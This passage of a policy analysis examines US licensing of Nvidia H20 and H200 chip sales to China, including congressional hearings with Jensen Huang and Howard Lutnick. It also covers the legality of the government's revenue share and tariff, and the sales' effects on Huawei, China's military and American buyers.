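Rounds' anti-smuggling bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, got much further. It passed the Senate unanimously in May 2026 and went to the House. The bill would amend ECRA to create a BIS program that rewards whistleblowers for reporting illegal exports, according to his office's *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. Because it targets illegal exports, senators who approved of Trump's licenses could also vote for it.

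### Warren's letters with Banks

Banks was also Warren's most consistent Republican partner on the committee. On July 11, 2025, while the H20 halt was still in force, they wrote to Huang and urged him not to undermine US export restrictions during his upcoming trip to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Ask Nvidia CEO to Uphold US Export Controls During China Trip* (2025). Days later, Nvidia disclosed that the administration would let it resume H20 sales.

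Warren found another Republican partner on July 31, when she and Rounds wrote to Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio about keeping AI infrastructure in the United States. They said export controls discouraged companies from moving the technology abroad and helped prevent its misuse, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Senators Warren and Rounds Call on Secretary Lutnick and Secretary Rubio* (2025). Rounds evidently supported controls in general, but we can't infer from that what he thought of the H20 decision two weeks earlier.

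Warren and Banks went further on March 23, 2026, when they asked Lutnick to suspend Nvidia's export licenses for China and Southeast Asia. As a reason, they cited the $510 million Supermicro smuggling case, which prosecutors had just brought and which concerned chips Nvidia had already sold.

The smuggling case bears on the licenses because their conditions depend heavily on what exporters know about their customers. If the allegations are true and the co-founder of a longtime Nvidia partner helped divert servers without Nvidia noticing, BIS has less reason to rely on exporters' assurances about their customers. The case does not prove that a licensed buyer such as Alibaba would misuse its chips. Licensed H200 shipments to China had begun by July, so Lutnick's department did not stop the trade for long, if at all.

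### Megaspeed and the decision to call Huang and Lutnick

The committee's Republicans became much more active in November 2026, after reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia's chips. The New York Times had reported in October 2025 that US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed was helping Chinese companies get around export controls. According to the new reports, Huang had had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang (no relation), whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. China denied any involvement.

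Some administration officials also believed that Commerce Secretary Lutnick was delaying action against Megaspeed, according to reporting cited by Lotz and Pantazi. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that his department and others had agreed to put the company on a list of national security concerns, but that Commerce "has the pen." Lutnick had also received a highly classified memo about Huang's relationship. These reports raise a question about licensed sales too, because Commerce decides who may buy the H200.

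Warren had asked Scott in June to call Lutnick to testify. Pringle (2026) reports in *Senate Banking Committee asks Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to testify* that in mid-November Scott invited Huang to appear on December 3 and Lutnick a week later, and warned that the committee could subpoena them if they refused. Banks said on Fox News that Lutnick had gone against Trump's orders by letting Chinese customers buy high-end chips. Trump himself had approved the H200, though the complaint may be fair for Blackwell chips. Warren criticized the policy itself more harshly, demanding that Lutnick and Kessler explain why they had not closed loopholes in the controls.

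### What senators objected to at the December hearing

Most of the hearing on December 3, 2026, was about chips reaching China illegally and Huang's links to Megaspeed. "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut," Scott said in the opening statement transcribed by Hendrix. It is safer to read this as an attack on evasion, because Scott had just been talking about smuggling, intermediaries in other countries and Chinese developers using chips remotely, and he did not mention the H200 licenses. Taken literally, his statement would also rule out licensed H200 sales.

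Britt challenged the licensed sales, pressing Huang for a yes or no on whether Nvidia should be able to sell to China, according to Raw Story's *Huang snaps at GOP senator as she grills him* (2026). Huang said "previous-generation technologies should be able to compete around the world," but only if the government allowed it. Britt replied that if he thought China was a threat and his product could determine a nation's security, it was "totally unacceptable" to want to sell it there, with or without conditions.

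Mollman and Feldman described this exchange as a central disagreement of the hearing. Huang had a somewhat better case for calling the H200 old than he would have had a year earlier, because Nvidia had begun shipping Vera Rubin, which is two generations newer. But Britt's objection did not depend on the chip's age and would also apply to the H20. The White House's position was closer to Huang's. Its spokesperson, Matthew Middleton, told Newsweek that "America's most advanced chips" must go to American developers, which would still allow sales of older ones to China.

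Andy Kim raised another problem with the licensing system, saying Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had testified the day before that he had been able to help shape Commerce's export rules before they came out. According to Kim, Teter had also shared draft directives with Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, both of which already had approval to buy H200s or later got it. Companies often comment on rules that affect them, but showing drafts to the Chinese firms those rules are supposed to control is much harder to defend. So far, only Kim's summary of this testimony is public.

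Huang denied that Nvidia had broken the rules, saying he believed it had "not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them. He said the smuggling happened further down the supply chain, after manufacturers had built the chips into computers, and that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted any, according to CBS News, though Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed. He also described a new system, Fleet Intelligence, that helps verify where chips are, but admitted that some customers and countries might not accept it.

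Ricketts told him, "I don't believe a single word that you say." *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator had already demanded the letters that Commerce sent Nvidia about Megaspeed. The letters could help test Huang's defense because they would show what the government had told Nvidia and when.

### The Justice Department's statement and the call for Lutnick

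A Justice Department official told Newsweek on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Attorney General Todd Blanche repeated this on December 6. He said the department had several investigations into companies that might be breaking export laws and that Nvidia had helped with them, according to ABC News' *Blanche* (2026). But he said anyone at Nvidia found to have committed a crime would face charges, Ma (2026) reported in *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'*.

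That is good evidence that prosecutors had no case against Huang in early December, but it doesn't show that they had "exonerated" him, as Trump claimed. Gooding reports in *DOJ Pressed on Trump’s Claim Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Was ‘Exonerated’* that Blanche said on November 24 he had seen nothing to suggest that Huang was under investigation. At the hearing, Warren asked Huang whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling, and he answered, "Not that I recall."

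The Republicans were also willing to use their power against Lutnick. Tillis was already blocking some Commerce nominees, and said Lutnick's reluctance to appear had "cost him two more holds." Earlier on the day of Huang's hearing, Lutnick had promised on X to appear on December 17, but the committee authorized the subpoena anyway. Tillis and the other Republicans who supported the subpoena wanted to know what Lutnick had done about smuggling, and their support was not a vote against the H200 sales.

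If Warren becomes chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, she could put a new version of the GAIN AI Act to a committee vote and seek the H200 decision records that Lutnick never gave her. Changing the law would be harder, because a bill would also have to pass the House and get either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

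## Are the payments lawful, and do the sales help China?

The government arranged to take its share of H20 sales from Nvidia's revenue and its share of H200 sales through an import tariff. Critics object to both payments on the grounds that federal law forbids charging for export licenses and the Constitution forbids taxing exports.

| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 15 percent | 25 percent |
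| What the rate applies to | Nvidia's revenue from Chinese buyers | The value of the chips when they enter the United States |
| Payment on $1 billion | $150 million | $250 million |

A chip's import value can differ from its final price. If Nvidia declares a batch of H200s at $800 million and sells them in China for $1 billion, the tariff is $200 million, or 20 percent of the revenue from the sale.

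### The ban on license fees

Under section 4815(c) of ECRA, "no fee may be charged in connection with" an application for an export license. The 15 percent payment looks like such a fee. Trump said he had told Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something," in return for releasing the chips. Fifteen House Democrats cited that remark in a September 2025 letter calling the deal unlawful (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, 2025).

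A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licenses did not list the payment as a condition. That could be a defense, but the ban covers any fee charged in connection with an application, so the defense works only if Nvidia could have refused to pay and still received its licenses.

The administration has a better defense for the tariff because it rests on a different law, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. That law lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. ArentFox Schiff suggested that the government may have chosen this route to get its 25 percent without breaching the fee ban. Vivian Dong, a lawyer at the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, argued in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026) that the maneuver fails because the government only moved collection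 from licensing to customs.

The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) is more cautious. It notes that the phrase "in connection with" could cover a fee charged under another statute, but that no court appears to have interpreted the ban.

The tariff also has to satisfy section 232. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law, but it observed that section 232 does authorize duties. It is less clear whether this tariff adjusts imports, as section 232 requires. Trump argued that the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips, yet he exempted nearly all chips imported for American use. The tariff therefore falls mainly on chips that enter the country only because BIS requires testing there, and taxing those does little to reduce dependence. Supporters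 can answer that Nvidia could avoid the tariff by making its China-bound chips in the United States, which would serve the stated purpose.

### The ban on export taxes

The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from any state, and the Supreme Court has applied it strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), the Court struck down a federal tax on insurance premiums as applied to export shipments, upholding an earlier ruling that a tax on insuring exports amounts to a tax on the exports. In *United States v. United States Shoe* (1998), it struck down a harbor charge on exports of 0.125 percent of the cargo's value. The government had called the charge a user fee, but the Court allows user fees only if they fairly match the services an exporter receives, and an expensive cargo does not necessarily use more of a harbor than a cheap one.

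Neither the H20 payment nor the H200 payment would qualify as a user fee. Testing a thousand H200s costs about the same whatever their price, but the tariff doubles if their declared value doubles. The administration does not appear to have argued that either payment is a user fee.

For the H20, the administration has a simpler defense. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan and Nvidia can ship it to China from there, so it may never be an article "exported from any State." Dong acknowledged that some cases support this narrower reading, though the Supreme Court has not settled the point. That defense is not available for the H200, which has to be shipped to China from the United States. By requiring that route, the administration made the payment look less like a license fee and more like an export tax.

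The administration can still argue that it taxes the H200 as an import, and that the Court permits general taxes that happen to fall on exporters. Customs records would help test that argument. If importers have paid the tariff on a substantial number of chips that stayed in the United States, it looks like a real import tariff. If they have paid it only on chips bound for China, the government is in effect charging for the chips' export, and it would probably lose under the Court's precedents. Congress could fix the license-fee problem by amending ECRA, but it cannot authorize an export tax.

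### What the government collected, and who could sue

The H20 deal can have raised little money. Nvidia reported about $60 million in H20 revenue under the August 2025 licenses in its annual report for the year that ended in January 2026, and 15 percent of that is about $9 million. A Wall Street research firm had estimated that the arrangement would bring in about $2 billion, according to the Tax Policy Center. No public record that Nvidia paid the $9 million has been found.

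The tariff should have raised far more. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to October 25 would yield $600 million in tariff receipts if the declared value equaled the revenue. No published figure for these receipts has been found either.

Those receipts would also help explain the 600,000 H200s reportedly sitting in Hong Kong. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion and the tariff on them would be $4.5 billion. Nvidia could not have booked most of those sales earlier in the year. The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) reports that the first H200 shipments made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion in data center revenue in the quarter to July. The two quarters together total less than $3.3 billion, enough for about 110,000 chips at that price. Unless Nvidia had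 delivered hundreds of thousands of chips without yet recording them as sold, the 600,000 figure is wrong or many of the chips came by another route.

To challenge either payment in court, a plaintiff has to show that the payment harmed them and that a ruling would help. Dong named many possible plaintiffs, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that could lose Chinese customers, AI developers that compete with the buyers, and Americans waiting for chips. She argues that Trump would not have granted the licenses without the money, so the payments caused whatever harm the licenses do. This argument is more convincing for the H20 than for the H200. The January rule does not mention a payment, so BIS could keep approving H200 exports even if a court struck down the tariff, and a competitor would then be no better off.

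States that tax Nvidia's profits would not face that difficulty, because the payment itself injures them. If a state taxes profits at 8 percent and accounts for 10 percent of Nvidia's sales, and Nvidia absorbs a $250 million tariff, the state loses about $2 million in tax revenue.

The Congressional Research Service was less sure that a suitable plaintiff would come forward. Nvidia has little reason to sue because it could lose the licenses if it won. Two of its shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, arguing that ECRA prohibits the payments, but they asked for company records, not an end to the arrangement. No known lawsuit has sought to strike down either payment.

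### How much computing power China could gain

On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the best public figures on what Washington approved. Warren and Meeks had been unable to publish this kind of licensing data in March. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved 879,000 of the more than 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips requested for Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

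Comparing that with Huawei's output shows how much it could matter. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. By published specifications, its main chip, the Ascend 910C, has about 80 percent of the H200's computing power, so 200,000 of them would equal roughly 160,000 H200s. The table also shows the comparison if Huawei had tripled its output in 2026.

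| Chips for China | Number | Compared with Huawei's 2025 maximum | Compared with triple that output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by Washington | 879,000 | 5.5 times | 1.8 times |
| Reported in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 3.8 times | 1.3 times |
| Beijing's reported limit | under 200,000 | under 1.3 times | under 0.4 times |
| Sold in the quarter to October 25, at $30,000 each | 80,000 | 0.5 times | 0.2 times |

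These rough calculations count every approved chip as an H200, although AMD's MI325X scores about a third higher, and they leave out Huawei's Chinese competitors. They measure calculating speed but not memory bandwidth. Even so, the approvals were large enough to transform China's supply, while the sales Nvidia reported were a useful addition to it.

Chinese government restrictions account for most of the difference between the two. In January 2026, Chinese officials reportedly told companies not to buy H200s unless necessary, and customs stopped clearing them, according to Mayer Brown. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) repeats a report by The Information that by July the government was offering permission for limited quantities to train models, while steering companies toward Chinese chips for running them. The article also gives a reported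 limit of fewer than 200,000 chips.

The limit on imports may understate what Chinese companies gained. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. A Chinese developer can train a model on chips in a foreign data center and bring the finished weights back to China. A list of where the licensed chips are running would therefore measure China's gain better than its customs figures.

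Chinese companies want more H200s than they are getting. By late October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. That is roughly $115,000 per chip. Buyers would not pay so much if Huawei could supply an equivalent chip at a normal price.

### Whether the sales slow Huawei

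Lutnick, Sacks and Huang argued that American chips would take business away from Huawei. That depends on whether Huawei is short of customers or short of chips. If Chinese companies wanted a million chips and Huawei could make only 200,000, Nvidia could sell them another 500,000 without reducing Huawei's sales. Nvidia's sales would start to replace Huawei's only once the combined supply exceeded demand.

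The high prices suggest that China is still short of chips. If so, licensed H200s mostly supplement Huawei's output. Beijing is also protecting Huawei by reserving much of the work of running models for domestic chips. James wrote in August that domestic chips had already cornered the Chinese market. If that is right, the H200 arrived too late to stop Huawei from winning customers.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. The cards are less powerful than the H200 and comply with US export limits. The orders give the administration some support because they show that China's largest AI companies still want to build on Nvidia's products, as supporters of the sales hoped. But they also weaken the case for selling the H200, because if Nvidia can keep these customers with weaker chips,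 the US government does not need to license stronger ones for that purpose.

After a classified briefing in April, the Republican chairmen of the House intelligence and foreign affairs committees said that export controls had strengthened America's lead, which is nearly the opposite of Huang's conclusion (Crawford and Mast, 2026). They did not publish the evidence, so outsiders can give their statement only limited weight. Records of Huawei's unsold stock and canceled orders would be more useful. The administration's argument would look much stronger if Huawei started having trouble selling its chips after H200s arrived.

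### What is known about military use

Four of the approved buyers are on the Defense Department's list of companies it says have ties to China's military. Their listing does not by itself show what they will do with the chips.

| Buyer | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| Total | 272,000 |

These companies received about 31 percent of the approvals. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called the share "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had done a serious security review. He described the chips as "shipped" to the companies, but the House figures cover approvals, and nobody has published how many chips each company received. Some buyers were added to the list only after Commerce had cleared their licenses, according to a Bloomberg Law report cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia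 and AMD chips for China* (2026). Commerce could not have found those buyers on the list at the time, but it could have looked into the same ties.

Commerce replied that applicants must meet significant extra security requirements, including the confirmation about military users. Mast objected at a January hearing that private Chinese companies buy chips for work that will "ultimately assist militaries" hostile to the United States. The rule is poorly suited to stopping that, because an exporter can truthfully confirm that Tencent is not a military unit and Tencent can still train a model that the Chinese military later uses.

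No public evidence shows that China's military has used a licensed H200. That is only mildly reassuring, because the chips have been arriving for less than six months and outsiders can't see what runs on them. Inspectors could check that the chips are where the buyer said they would be, but to find out whether the chips serve the military, BIS would need records of what they run and who gets the resulting models. Chinese companies are unlikely to hand those over.

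### Whether American buyers lose out

The Democrats had good reason to worry about American supply when Trump approved H200 sales to China. Three weeks earlier, in its *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia told investors that "the clouds are sold out" and that customers were fully using even their older chips, including the Hopper family.

In January, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, wrote to Lutnick that a shortage of memory chips posed an "immediate challenge" under the new licensing rule. He expected the shortage to limit the number of licenses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). An H200 carries 141 gigabytes of fast memory and Nvidia's Blackwell B200 carries about 192, so the memory in 80,000 H200s would be enough for about 59,000 B200s. If Nvidia had built all 879,000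 approved chips from new parts, they would have used as much memory as about 645,000 B200s.

The sales to China probably displaced few chips for American buyers. In the quarter to July 26, Nvidia's revenue from customers with US headquarters was $60.1 billion, up from $32.9 billion a year earlier, while licensed H200s brought in less than $0.9 billion. Chips that Nvidia already had in stock would have displaced no new production. But growing sales do not mean that every American buyer got chips on time, and universities and startups could have waited longer without much effect on Nvidia's total sales.

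The certification in the January rule is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's own statements. Mayer Brown explained that the promise not to divert factory capacity covers "similar or more advanced chips" for US users. These include Blackwell, which uses the same TSMC manufacturing processes as the H200. Yet in its report for the quarter to July 26, Nvidia (2026) told investors that it was "currently experiencing certain supply constraints" as it prepared to ship both Blackwell and its newer Rubin systems.

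Both statements could be true. The shortage might have involved parts that the H200 does not use, or the H200s might have come from existing stock. BIS has not published the certifications or the data behind them. Those records would show which explanation is right, especially alongside production dates and delivery times for American customers. If the report of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong is accurate, the more obvious harm to American buyers is that TSMC and its suppliers used scarce capacity on chips that are now in storage.
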